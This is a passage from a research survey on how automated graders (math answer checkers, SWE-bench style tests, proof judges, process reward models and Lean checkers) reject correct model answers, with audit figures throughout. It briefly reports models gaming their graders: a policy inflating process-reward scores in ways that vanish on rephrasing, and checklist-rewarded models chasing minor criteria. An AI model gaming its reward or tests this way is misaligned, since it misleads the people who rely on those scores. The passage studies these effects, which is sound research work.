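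The choice of configuration can therefore matter as much as the choice of software. The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Developers can also combine them. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment*, part of a library for training models, sets Math-Verify to look for both LaTeX and plain expressions, so the 53.8% may describe a set-up that few training runs use.

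About half of the equivalent rewrites (15,704 of 31,266) involved spaces and punctuation, so these would make up a large share of the failures even if they were no harder than the rest. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of them and 37.5% of rewritten sets, but sets account for only 3.8% of its failures because the test included so few of them. The result is still useful to anyone repairing a checker, since a stray full stop is much easier to fix than the handling of sets.

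The rewrites are artificial, so none of these percentages is a false-negative rate for real responses. Xin also trained no models. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, because sets and intervals were very rare among the collected ones. Leaving out the synthetic answers changed the range only slightly, to 57.5%–88.3%.

The follow-up study by Xin found smaller differences on real output. It graded almost 200,000 responses from a small model under four sets of rules, ranging from exact text matching to a lenient version that handles fractions, percentages and reordered lists. Exact matching accepted 24.7% of the responses, and the lenient rules accepted 26.3%. For any two sets of rules, at most 0.83% of groups contained a response whose advantage was positive under one set and negative under the other.

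That is only partly reassuring, because all four could make the same mistake. Human annotators labelled 5,556 of the responses, sampled by answer form and by whether the rules agreed, and exact matching was right on 75.9% of them. On answers with a unit written in words, exact matching was right 60.3% of the time and numerical comparison was always right.

The follow-up also found that some answer forms lead to errors across whole groups of responses, and others to errors on single responses. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.69 for answers with square roots, but only 0.09 for answers with trailing spaces. If these errors are mostly wrong rejections, the policy will often get no signal from a problem when the answers contain square roots, while a trailing space is more likely to result in a penalty for one correct response.

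### When an unusual method gives an unusual answer

All of these studies measure the rejection of correct answers because of their form. The method used to solve a problem can affect an answer checker's verdict only if it changes how the final answer is written. This is almost impossible on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

For some kinds of answer, the choice of method can decide whether a correct solution is rewarded. When integrating sin x · cos x, substituting u = sin x gives ½ sin²x + C, while substituting u = cos x gives −½ cos²x + C. Both are correct because the arbitrary constant C absorbs the difference of ½ between them. But a checker that treats C as an ordinary symbol and subtracts one answer from the other gets ½ instead of zero, so it rejects whichever one differs from its reference answer.

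Huang and colleagues give an example of a wrong rejection that may be similar. The problem asks how many points inside a polygon with n sides are crossings of diagonals, if no three diagonals meet at one point. The reference answer is the number of ways to choose four corners out of n, which follows because every four corners produce exactly one crossing. The model answered n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which is the same number. It may have reached this form by a different route, such as counting the crossings along each diagonal, but it may just as well have used the four-corner argument and multiplied out the result. The paper shows only the final answers, so we can't tell.

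A method causes a rejection in this way only when the answer has more than one natural form, the response leaves the answer in the form the method produces, and the checker treats equivalent forms as different. This should be rare when answers are plain numbers and more common with antiderivatives, general formulas and descriptions of infinite solution sets. A policy can also avoid these rejections fairly easily by keeping the method and rewriting the last line, much as the models trained by Egashira and colleagues changed their formatting.

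Developers often avoid this difficulty. Xu and colleagues note that problems with hard-to-check answers are frequently missing from training sets. The checker then can't wrongly reject an unusual method on those problems, but the policy gets no practice on them either.

None of the audits recorded which method a response used, so it is unknown how often a mathematics checker penalises a method because of the form of its answer. Researchers could find out with existing techniques. They could sort correct responses to the same problem by method, as Petrov and colleagues did with competition solutions, and compare how often the checker rejects each group.

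## How often do software tests reject working solutions?

Many of the programming tasks that developers use to test and train models come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Audits have found that between about a fifth and just over half of these tasks have tests that can reject a working solution. The tests reject a smaller share of working solutions, probably around 10% on the best-studied benchmark.

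### Tests written to confirm one fix

The benchmark SWE-bench set the pattern for these tasks. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or feature request that a project's developers have already resolved. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The grader then runs tests that the model never sees. Some come from the developers' fix and should go from failing to passing, while others check that the patch has not broken anything.

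The developers wrote these tests to confirm the fix they had chosen, so the tests may depend on its details. For example, the issue for the task django-16667 reports that a date field in Django, a framework for building websites, crashes if someone submits a very large number as the year, month or day. The issue does not specify what the field should return instead. The developers' fix returns the text "0-0-0", and the test accepts only that. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that a fix could just as well return the submitted values, as the field already does with other invalid dates. That fix would stop the crash but fail the test.

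A test is overspecified if it requires a detail that the task never stated, so that some correct programs fail it. The detail can be of several kinds:

| Task | What the issue describes | What the tests also require |
|---|---|---|
| pandas-53409 | a kind of input that should now trigger a warning | the developers' exact warning sentence |
| django-11790 | a length limit missing from a web page | storing the limit as the number 255, although the text "255" gives the same page |
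| pylint-4551 | a diagram tool that ignores some information in the code | a new function called `get_annotation` |
| sympy-18199 | a function that misses one root of an equation | fixes for two other issues that the developers solved at the same time |

The warning sentence is a matter of form, like the notation of a mathematical answer, but the function name depends on how the programmer organised the solution. A test that calls a particular internal function can therefore reject a program for its design.

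### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. The review was partly meant to remove tasks whose tests might reject valid solutions, but many remained, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. At least 82 of the tasks (59.4%) were flawed. In 49 of these, the tests enforced specific implementation details, and in 26 they checked behaviour that the description never mentioned. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

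The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. Overspecified tests make a task hard to pass, so they are bound to be common among these tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, and a model can pass an overspecified test if it happens to make the choice the test requires.

A model can also pass by remembering the original fix. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning on this task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a task's tests are fair.

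OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A pipeline of AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. Human engineers, five of whom reviewed each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither figure includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

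These percentages include tasks with the opposite problem, where the tests check too little and accept incomplete work. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the pipeline. That leaves roughly a quarter of the benchmark with a different main fault, such as overly strict tests, requirements missing from the prompt or a misleading prompt. Any of these can make a reasonable solution fail.

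### Would every reasonable fix pass?

Aggarwal and Hu used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for overspecified tests without a new round of expert review. They asked each model to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the issue but haven't seen the tests or the original fix, and to judge whether every correct fix these developers might reasonably write would pass the tests.

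The judges scored each task from 1 to 4. A 1 or 2 means every reasonable fix would pass. A 3 means the tests require one of several valid choices in the program's visible behaviour, such as the exact text of an error message. A 4 means the tests depend on how the programmer wrote the fix, for instance by calling a private function. The researchers flagged a task only if both judges gave it a 3 or 4.

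To measure the judges' accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu tried them on 206 tasks where the answer was already known. Earlier human audits had found 112 overspecified, and the judges flagged 100 of these (89%). The other 94 had tests that three engineers had approved, and at least 90% of the leading AI agents had solved them with differing patches. The judges flagged four of these (4%). In all four, they had correctly identified a choice that the issue left open, but nearly every agent had made the choice that the tests required, so an overspecified test can be harmless in practice.

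The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The Pro figure is less certain because the judges caught only 78% of the known cases there, compared with 97% of those from the original SWE-bench, and the researchers had no Pro tasks with tests known to be fair. All the validation tasks were relatively clear cases, so the judges' accuracy on borderline ones is unknown.

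Only 39 of the flagged tasks in Verified (8% of the benchmark) and 115 in Pro (16%) scored a 4. These are the closest counts in the software studies of tasks that penalise an unusual method, although a 4 can also mean that the tests require an arbitrary output value.

On average, the 30 leading agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks in Verified and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but difficulty does not explain the whole gap, which exceeds 50 percentage points at every difficulty level that human annotators assigned. The agents might still have failed the flagged tasks because their patches were wrong.

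### What happens when the tests are loosened

Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 failed patches by the leading agents on 108 of the flagged tasks. Each had failed only the tests of the new behaviour and broken nothing that worked before. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests to remove requirements that the issue didn't specify. The researchers accepted a rewrite only if the original fix still passed and the unfixed code still failed. With the looser tests, 1,331 of the patches (61%) passed.

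In one of these tasks, pylint-4661, a tool should keep its data in a standard data folder according to the issue, but the tests require the cache folder. None of the 30 agents' patches passed the original tests, and all 30 passed the looser ones. However, the looser tests would also accept some folders that nothing in the issue supports.

Loosening a test lets more patches through whether or not the test was too strict. As a control, the researchers made the same model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the 417 patches that had previously failed on these tasks, 120 (29%) now passed. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120, and on the other 74 tasks only 8% of the patches passed. The researchers inspected some of the newly passing patches from those five tasks. In four of the tasks, the inspected patches fixed the reported case but missed a related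 one that the removed requirement had covered, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

The control shows that passing a loosened test does not prove a patch correct, so 61% is an upper limit on the share of failed patches that deserved to pass. Subtracting 29 from 61 would go too far the other way, because only incorrect patches can pass undeservedly. Suppose that the looser tests accept every correct patch and 29% of the incorrect ones. If a share c of the failed patches is correct, then

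c + 0.29 · (1 − c) = 0.61

and c is about 45%. With the 8% from the other 74 control tasks in place of 29%, c is about 58%. These are rough estimates, since the rewrites of flagged tasks were more extensive than those in the control and may have let through more incorrect patches. The 29% is itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 45%.

In another comparison, the model received the same instructions for flagged and unflagged tasks and could leave the tests unchanged. It did so for all 79 unflagged tasks, while 49% of the failed patches on flagged tasks passed its looser tests. This is limited support for the flags, because the model had also been one of the two judges and may have repeated its earlier decisions.

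The study's data allow a rough estimate of the false-negative rate, which none of these percentages measures. The original tests had accepted 11,162 of the 30 agents' patches. If all of these and all 1,331 newly passing patches are correct, the tests wrongly rejected about 11% of correct patches. The estimate falls to 8% if only 45% of the 2,186 failed patches were correct. It rises to 13% if, instead, a fifth of the accepted patches were wrong, which is about the share that stronger tests reject. The same calculation gives about 55% for the flagged tasks alone, which are a minority of the benchmark. The tests for most tasks grade correct patches fairly.

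### When models write the tests

Tests from GitHub also often accept wrong patches, and researchers have tried to catch these by having models write more tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the test suites of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or about 20%.

GPT-5 could see the original fix while it wrote the tests, so it risked turning details of that fix into requirements. To reduce this risk, the researchers had the model look for tests that were too specific to the original fix and make them more general. They also had it write variations on the fix and loosen any test that rejected an equivalent variation. When they inspected the 500 test suites by hand, 53 still contained requirements specific to the original fix, which they corrected. Yu and colleagues call this a false-negative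 rate of 10.6%, but it is the share of tasks with overly specific tests, not the share of correct patches rejected.

Programming contests avoid some of these problems because they normally state exactly what a program should read and print, so tests don't need to depend on an unstated function name or error message. Machine-written tests can still reject correct programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model write code that generates test inputs, and took the expected outputs from human-written programs that had passed the existing tests. On a sample of 257 problems, the new tests reduced the average share of incorrect programs that passed from 8.3% to 2.1%, but they also reduced the average pass rate of programs believed to be correct from 99.99% to 89.98%.

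Some of these programs were wrong. On one problem, the new tests exposed bugs in three programs that the old tests had accepted. Other programs failed because the test input was so large that they ran out of time, or because the input broke the rules stated in the problem. Some problems have several valid outputs, such as any route that meets certain conditions, and a test that compares a program's output with a single stored one rejects the other valid outputs. Because some of the rejections were correct, the 10-point drop is an upper limit on the rate of wrong rejections.

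The losses were very uneven. The pass rate of supposedly correct programs did not change on 121 of the 257 problems, but it fell by more than 50 percentage points on 20 of them. Before training, Chambon and colleagues removed tests that too many of these programs failed, then discarded problems on which more than a quarter of the programs still failed. This cleaning requires a supply of programs that are probably correct, which contest sites have but most GitHub issues lack.

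Without such checks, tests can reject nearly all correct solutions to a problem. Chambon and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the original tests did this on more than 4,000 problems in the dataset they started from, a large collection of contest problems from DeepMind.

### The same fault in training sets

Builders of training sets usually make their GitHub tasks the same way as SWE-bench, checking only that the original code fails the tests and the developers' fix passes them. Other correct patches may still fail the tests and earn no reward. Training sets also generally lack the human review that went into SWE-bench Verified, so overspecified tests should be at least as common in them.

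The most direct evidence comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which audited a training set called SWE-Gym. Two AI systems, one based on Claude and the other on GPT, examined each requirement in the tests that fail before a fix and must pass after it. When a requirement looked too strict, they wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the original fix in that detail, and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected such a patch and the system that wrote it still considered it reasonable. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) were flawed, and both systems upheld the verdict on 963 (48%).

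Some of these verdicts are probably too harsh. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements without knowing the systems' verdicts, and they agreed that the task left the matter open in 33. Human annotators in an earlier project examined 1,875 of the same tasks and marked 39% as having tests or fixes that go beyond the issue. Even that is more than the 23% that Aggarwal and Hu found in SWE-bench Verified, although the criteria differ.

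Other training sets seem to have fewer overspecified tests. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model audit 17,861 tasks from three collections. It judged the tests too restrictive or aimed at the wrong behaviour in 4,028 tasks (23%). In another 1,233 (7%), the tests required something the issue did not mention, so the researchers rewrote the issues and kept the tasks. The most common fault was overly loose tests, which affected 5,351 tasks (30%). Liu and colleagues put each task in only one category, so some of the loose tests may also have been too strict in other ways.

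Overspecified tests are therefore probably about as common in similar training sets as they are in benchmarks, and may be more common. Their effect on training also depends on how often the model passes them. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 SWE-Gym tasks. Of the tasks the model had never solved in eight attempts before training, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it had sometimes solved. Many of the tasks that seemed too hard for the model were therefore badly graded. In one, the tests required a particular error message. After the researchers added a sentence giving the message, the model succeeded in seven of eight attempts, up from none.

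The flawed tasks that the model had never solved contributed almost nothing to training, because every response in a group usually got the same reward, zero. These tasks made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the groups in which rewards differed. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the groups with differing rewards. Developers often discard tasks that a model never solves, but the flawed tasks this removes are mainly ones that had little effect.

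The pandas task in the table above shows what a policy can learn from the flawed tasks that remain. In one group of eight patches, all added the warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only the test that checks the wording. Those four each got an advantage of −0.25 (this training run did not divide by the standard deviation). If they were otherwise correct, fair grading would have given each of them +0.25.

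Another task rewarded the model for an unrequested change. The issue called for splitting long results into pages for one function, but the tests also required this for a second function. In 30 of 40 attempts, the model's patch failed only the test of the second function. The single rewarded attempt was the only one that changed that function.

To estimate how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect requirements from 20 flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved. About 30% of its failed attempts on those tasks then passed. As in the study by Aggarwal and Hu, some of these attempts may have been wrong in ways that only the removed requirement would have caught.

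These errors are probably harder for a policy to adapt to than a checker that rejects certain notation. The models trained by Egashira and colleagues could avoid rejection on every problem by changing one habit. But learning the exact wording of a warning in pandas doesn't help with a Django task, and neither task's prompt contains the missing detail. The policy can memorise what each test requires if it sees the same task often enough, or it can get better at predicting what a project's developers would have done.

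## Do graders of proofs and reasoning steps accept unusual arguments?

Graders that read the reasoning can mark down a correct solution for its method. Researchers have seen judges do this but have not measured how often. They have measured how often judges disagree with experts overall, and the more common error is accepting flawed proofs. Graders of individual steps vary much more, and one failed 72% of correct olympiad solutions.

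### Grading with a marking scheme

Many proof problems have no final answer to check, so developers often give the judge a reference solution and a seven-point marking scheme, as in mathematics competitions. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works using expert scores for 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems.

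One of the problems asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial must have a non-real root. Its marking scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case. It gives two points for using the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, two objects share a box) to show that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position. It gives two more for deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and the last two for showing that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots.

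The scheme allows two different proofs of the last step, but the other items describe a single route. If a proof avoids the pigeonhole principle, the judge has to work out which of its steps deserve those items' points. The human experts were told to treat the scheme as a detailed reference rather than a rigid checklist. Ma and colleagues tested the judges with both flexible and strict instructions. Under the flexible instructions, judges could give a valid alternative the points for the step it replaces, and under the strict ones, they had to penalize any deviation from the scheme. The table shows how far two judges' average scores were above or below the experts' on the 0 to 7 scale.

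| What the judge received besides the problem and the proof | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.92 | +1.50 |
| Reference solution | +0.48 | +1.29 |
| Marking scheme | −0.38 | +0.15 |
| Both, with flexible instructions | −0.01 | +0.63 |
| Both, with strict instructions | −0.30 | +0.32 |

Strict instructions lowered both judges' scores by about 0.3 points. This made o3 too harsh but brought Gemini, which had been too generous, closer to the experts. Tightening the instructions to correct a weaker judge's leniency may therefore make a stronger judge reject good proofs.

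These averages mostly reflect poor proofs, since even the best of the three models scored six or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. They don't show how a strict judge grades a complete proof that uses a different approach.

### Signs of bias towards the reference

The most direct evidence of such bias comes from a university course. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) collected 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. Three graduate and three undergraduate teaching assistants split the grading so that each answer had one grader from each group. OpenAI's o3-mini graded the same answers using the instructor's solution and a rubric.

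The graduate and undergraduate assistants gave the same grade for solution quality in 87% of cases. The model agreed with the graduates in 67% and with the undergraduates in 63%. The gap was widest on the last part, where the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the model only 33% of the time.

Mahinpei and colleagues read through the disagreements and found that the model sometimes compared an answer with the instructor's solution and gave it a lower grade if the approach differed significantly. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. But often the model gave a lower grade because it judged a real mistake more severely than the assistants did. They did not count how many disagreements each cause explains. The study covered only 30 students, one question and a small model from early 2025, so it shows that the bias can occur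 but not how common it is among current judges.

Ma and colleagues looked for faults in ProofGrader, their best judge, which combines five scores from o3 and uses the flexible instructions. It gave too little credit about as often as too much (12.2% and 10.8%). When it gave too little, it often penalized an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof, counted one flaw twice or deducted points for not justifying a very small step. None of these errors penalizes the method itself. Penalizing missteps could still affect unusual solutions more if a model is more likely to make them when using a method it knows less well.

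In the same study, o3 gave proofs that the experts had scored between 5 and 7 an average of 0.8 points more when it had the reference solution and marking scheme than when it had neither. This suggests that comparison with a reference doesn't routinely lower the scores of valid proofs, although the few good proofs that took a different route could still have lost points.

A proof's score also depends partly on which marking scheme the judge receives. When Ma and colleagues replaced the original schemes with newly generated ones, the scores o3 gave moved further from the experts' scores, even though the experts had not followed the original schemes strictly.

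### Most judges are too generous

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found far more undeserved passes than undeserved failures in relative terms. It compared seven judges with 48 experts on more than 1,300 proofs written by five models for 272 university-level problems. The experts were told to give full credit to any complete proof, including one that differed from the reference, and they passed 67.7% of the proofs.

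GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched the experts most closely across subjects, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3, the harshest judge, failed only 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed.

These rates make wrong rejections look rarer than they are, because most of the proofs were good. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of all proofs, or 741 out of every 1,000. Those 741 included about 123 of the 323 that the experts had failed and about 618 of the 677 that the experts had passed. It therefore wrongly rejected about 59 of the 677 good proofs, or 8.7%.

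A stronger policy shifts the balance further toward wrong rejections. The experts passed 86.4% of the proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best of the five models. At that pass rate, the same error rates would produce about 75 wrong rejections and 52 wrong acceptances per 1,000 proofs. A judge that looks lenient can therefore make most of its mistakes by rejecting good proofs, although its error rates may also change with the policy.

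The direction of the error also depends on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' on a scale of 0 to 1. In complex analysis, the averages for DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were 0.14 and 0.15 below the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute these low scores to the judges requiring steps that specialists leave out of standard calculations, which is close to what the teaching assistants' study found. In algorithms, two judges were slightly too harsh, and Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that they penalized correct pseudocode for departing from familiar templates. This is plausible, but the score differences alone cannot confirm it.

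In one experiment, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a course-specific rubric that told it to mark down proofs that relied on advanced theorems without deriving them. Experts had graded the proofs using a rubric without this rule. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' about as well when it used the course rubric (0.67) as when it used the experts' rubric (0.69). The judge seems to have relied mainly on its own assessment of whether a proof was correct. This makes a rubric less likely to lead this judge to reject a sound method, but it is also a problem for anyone who needs a judge to follow a rubric.

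The experts may also have rejected some valid proofs, and Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their study may undercount valid non-standard proofs. If a judge rejected a valid proof that the experts had also rejected, the study would count the judge's rejection as correct, so the true rate of wrong rejections could be higher than 12.3%.

The more recent olympiad study by Ospanov and colleagues also found mostly generous grading. With a reference solution and marking scheme, three of the four judges in its main comparison scored proofs between 1.35 and 2.24 points too high on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored them 0.69 points too low. The researchers made all 48 test proofs by inserting errors into reference solutions, so the study provides little evidence about how judges grade unusual methods.

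Correcting a judge's generosity can also make it too strict. Ospanov and colleagues had judges argue for each possible grade and then compare the arguments. This brought two of the generous judges to within 0.34 points of the experts' grades on average, but the third, Qwen3.5-27B, went from grading 1.73 points too high to 0.98 points too low.

### Using several reference solutions

A single reference solution shows a grader only one route to a proof, and a natural remedy is to supply more solutions. For *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum for competition mathematics. Their system first sorts these solutions into groups by similarity. It finds the group closest to the proof it has to grade, breaks that group's solution into main ideas and smaller steps, and divides seven points among them. It then looks for errors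 and gives a grade. A proof by a less common route can therefore get a marking scheme written for that route.

Mahdavi and colleagues also suggest that a judge might need references because it may be unable to complete a problem by the solution's approach, even if it can solve the problem in its own way. It then cannot easily tell how much progress an incomplete solution has made. Without references, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give incomplete proofs too many points but recognized nearly complete ones fairly well. The versions with references agreed better with human graders on two sets of competition proofs.

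RefGrader still depends on a known solution that takes the same approach as the proof. If a proof resembles none of the groups, the system matches it to the nearest one and builds the marking scheme from a solution with a different approach. It also treats any contradiction with the matched reference as an error in the proof. Two correct proofs cannot contradict each other about the same objects, but they may use the same letter for different things or make different temporary assumptions, which a careless judge could mistake for a contradiction. Better average agreement does not show how well the system grades unusual proofs, because most proofs presumably resemble a known solution.

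### Labelling steps by trying to finish them

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so one unfamiliar step can lower the reward for a whole correct argument. People can label its training steps, as they did for the widely used PRM800K dataset, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is Monte Carlo labelling, in which a second model tries several times to finish the solution from a given step. If it reaches the right final answer, the step counts as good.

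Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a second model try eight times to finish the solution from each step, and labelled the step correct if at least one attempt succeeded. A correct but unfamiliar step can still fail this test. If the second model can finish from such a step only 5% of the time, and the attempts are independent, all eight fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, so about two-thirds of such steps are labelled wrong. If it succeeds half the time, only 0.4% are mislabelled.

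With 59 attempts, the chance that they all fail on the unfamiliar step drops below 5%. However, the second model can also reach the right answer from a wrong step, either by correcting the mistake or by making another one that cancels it. If this happens in 5% of attempts, making 59 attempts would label the wrong step right in 95% of cases. More attempts therefore reject fewer valid steps but accept more wrong ones, because the method measures how well the second model can continue, not whether the step is valid.

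Zhang and colleagues compared models trained on different labels. For each test solution, the model had to find the first wrong step or conclude that there was none.

| Source of the training labels | Correct school-level solutions passed | Correct olympiad solutions passed | Errors located in wrong olympiad solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 95.3% | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| Judge | 99.0% | 97.1% | 24.7% |
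| Monte Carlo, initial trial | 90.2% | 28.0% | 13.2% |
| Monte Carlo, same solutions as the judge | 91.2% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| Monte Carlo, an earlier public dataset | 95.9% | 93.8% | 7.4% |

The second and fourth rows come from the same 860,000 solutions, so the difference in labels must be why one model passed 97.1% of correct olympiad solutions and the other only 41.3%. That fits the calculation above, since the model that finishes solutions to produce the Monte Carlo labels probably finishes fewer at olympiad level than at school level. But it could fail because a problem is hard or because a step is unusual, and the experiment does not separate the two. Monte Carlo labels also do not always produce a harsh grader. The model in the last row, trained on the earlier Math-Shepherd dataset, passed nearly everything, including most wrong solutions.

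Process reward models usually appear to accept too much. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on single steps, and four of them accepted wrong steps more often than they rejected right ones. One of the four, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95% of right steps and 69% of wrong ones. The exception was GenPRM-7B, which accepted only 52% of right steps. Models accept too much partly because 73% of the steps in PRM800K are right, so a model trained on them learns that "right" is usually a safe guess.

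A grader that rarely rejects correct steps can still fail many long, correct solutions. If it accepts each correct step with probability 0.95 and one rejected step fails the whole solution, a correct ten-step solution passes about 60% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent. They probably cluster in certain solutions, in which case more correct solutions would pass, but those with several unusual steps would be especially likely to fail.

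Agrawal and colleagues argue that wrong acceptances matter more than wrong rejections, and prove it for a system that samples many responses and picks one that the grader accepts. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and the grader accepts all of these and 30% of the incorrect ones. Then the chosen response is correct 77% of the time (0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3)), however many responses the system samples. If the grader makes only wrong rejections, the system can keep sampling until a correct response passes. This is a good argument about accuracy, but if the grader always rejects an unusual method, the system will only choose correct responses that use other methods.

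PRISM, the remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose, could introduce its own bias. It trains the grader to prefer a right step over a wrong one at the same point in a solution. To get more wrong steps without paying people to label them, it takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as wrong because it comes too early, such as writing down the root of a quadratic equation before simplifying the equation. These additions increased the training set from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000, so in most pairs the step labeled wrong is one that was moved earlier. PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted on one benchmark from 69.3% to 47.1%. But a strong solver may skip routine steps for good reason, and a grader trained this way might penalize that.

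The wording of a response can affect its score, as can the order of its steps. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy learned to get higher scores from a process reward model, but 43% of the gain disappeared when its responses were rephrased.

### Judging without a reference

A judge without a reference cannot mark a solution down for departing from one, but it depends more on its own ability to solve the problem. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then grade one another's responses without seeing the reference answers. They divided the problems into four equal-sized groups by difficulty, measured by how often the 15 models solved each problem.

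The judges recognized correct responses less often as the problems got harder, but their ability to catch wrong responses showed no clear trend. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study found that judges wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A likely reason is that the judge works through the problem itself, makes a mistake and then rejects a response that disagrees with its work. Zhou and colleagues searched the judges' written reasoning for such mistakes. They also found that models that solve problems better generally grade better.

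The 49.0% figure probably overstates how often judges reject sound reasoning. Zhou and colleagues counted a response as correct if its final answer was right, so they counted it as an error when a judge rejected a lucky guess or a flawed argument that reached the right answer. Nearly half of the problems came from the knowledge and logic sets, which are multiple-choice and so can be answered correctly by guessing. Lucky answers probably make up a larger share of correct answers on hard problems.

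Difficulty and unfamiliarity are also related but distinct. A correct response to a very hard problem is usually in the minority, but the solution can still be standard.

Even so, such a judge would be a poor source of rewards for hard problems. If only one of eight responses is correct and the judge rejects it about half the time, the policy loses about half its chances to learn from that response. Zhou and colleagues studied judges that select among finished responses, so they did not test this effect during training.

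Removing the reference and marking scheme can cause a model that scores proofs too high to score them too low. In the study by Ospanov and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B graded synthetic proofs without first writing out its reasoning. Its scores were on average 1.54 points too high with a reference and marking scheme, and 3.40 points too low without them.

### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts any valid proof, whatever its method, and does not need to be good at solving problems. But the argument must first be written in Lean, which can require steps that a mathematician would skip. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives the example of a "perfect set", a notion from topology with two equivalent definitions. A mathematician can move between them without comment, but in Lean the prover must first show that they are equivalent.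 The software around Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each inference, may also ban certain commands. One such command lets a compiled program settle a claim by calculation, which requires trusting far more code than the kernel. Banning it is reasonable, but it rules out some proofs because of their method.

A more serious risk is that the formal statement is wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problems. Their automatic tools flagged 4,833 possible faults, 398 of which came with a proof of an error, such as a counterexample to the theorem. These counts are not error rates, because the versions overlap and many of the unproven warnings may be harmless.

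In one case the mistake was already in the original problem, where the theorem to be proved is that whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, with u = y − 2x. This fails for x = 1 and y = 4, where u = 2, because 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3, so no valid argument can prove the theorem. The correct formula swaps x and u.

Translating problems into Lean causes similar trouble. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because those cannot be negative. A statement that uses natural numbers where the original problem meant integers may therefore be false, or true for the wrong reason. If it is false, every response gets zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If it is true but means something different, the checker will reject a correct proof of the intended theorem and accept a proof of the mistranslated one.

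## Do rubrics penalise good answers that their authors did not foresee?

Rubrics can penalise good answers that they did not anticipate, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens during training. In a test on spreadsheet tasks, judges using rubrics written from the task alone rarely failed correct work but often passed wrong work. Training studies have documented a related problem, in which models rewarded by checklist learn to satisfy many minor criteria and can get worse at the most important decision.

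### From criteria to a reward

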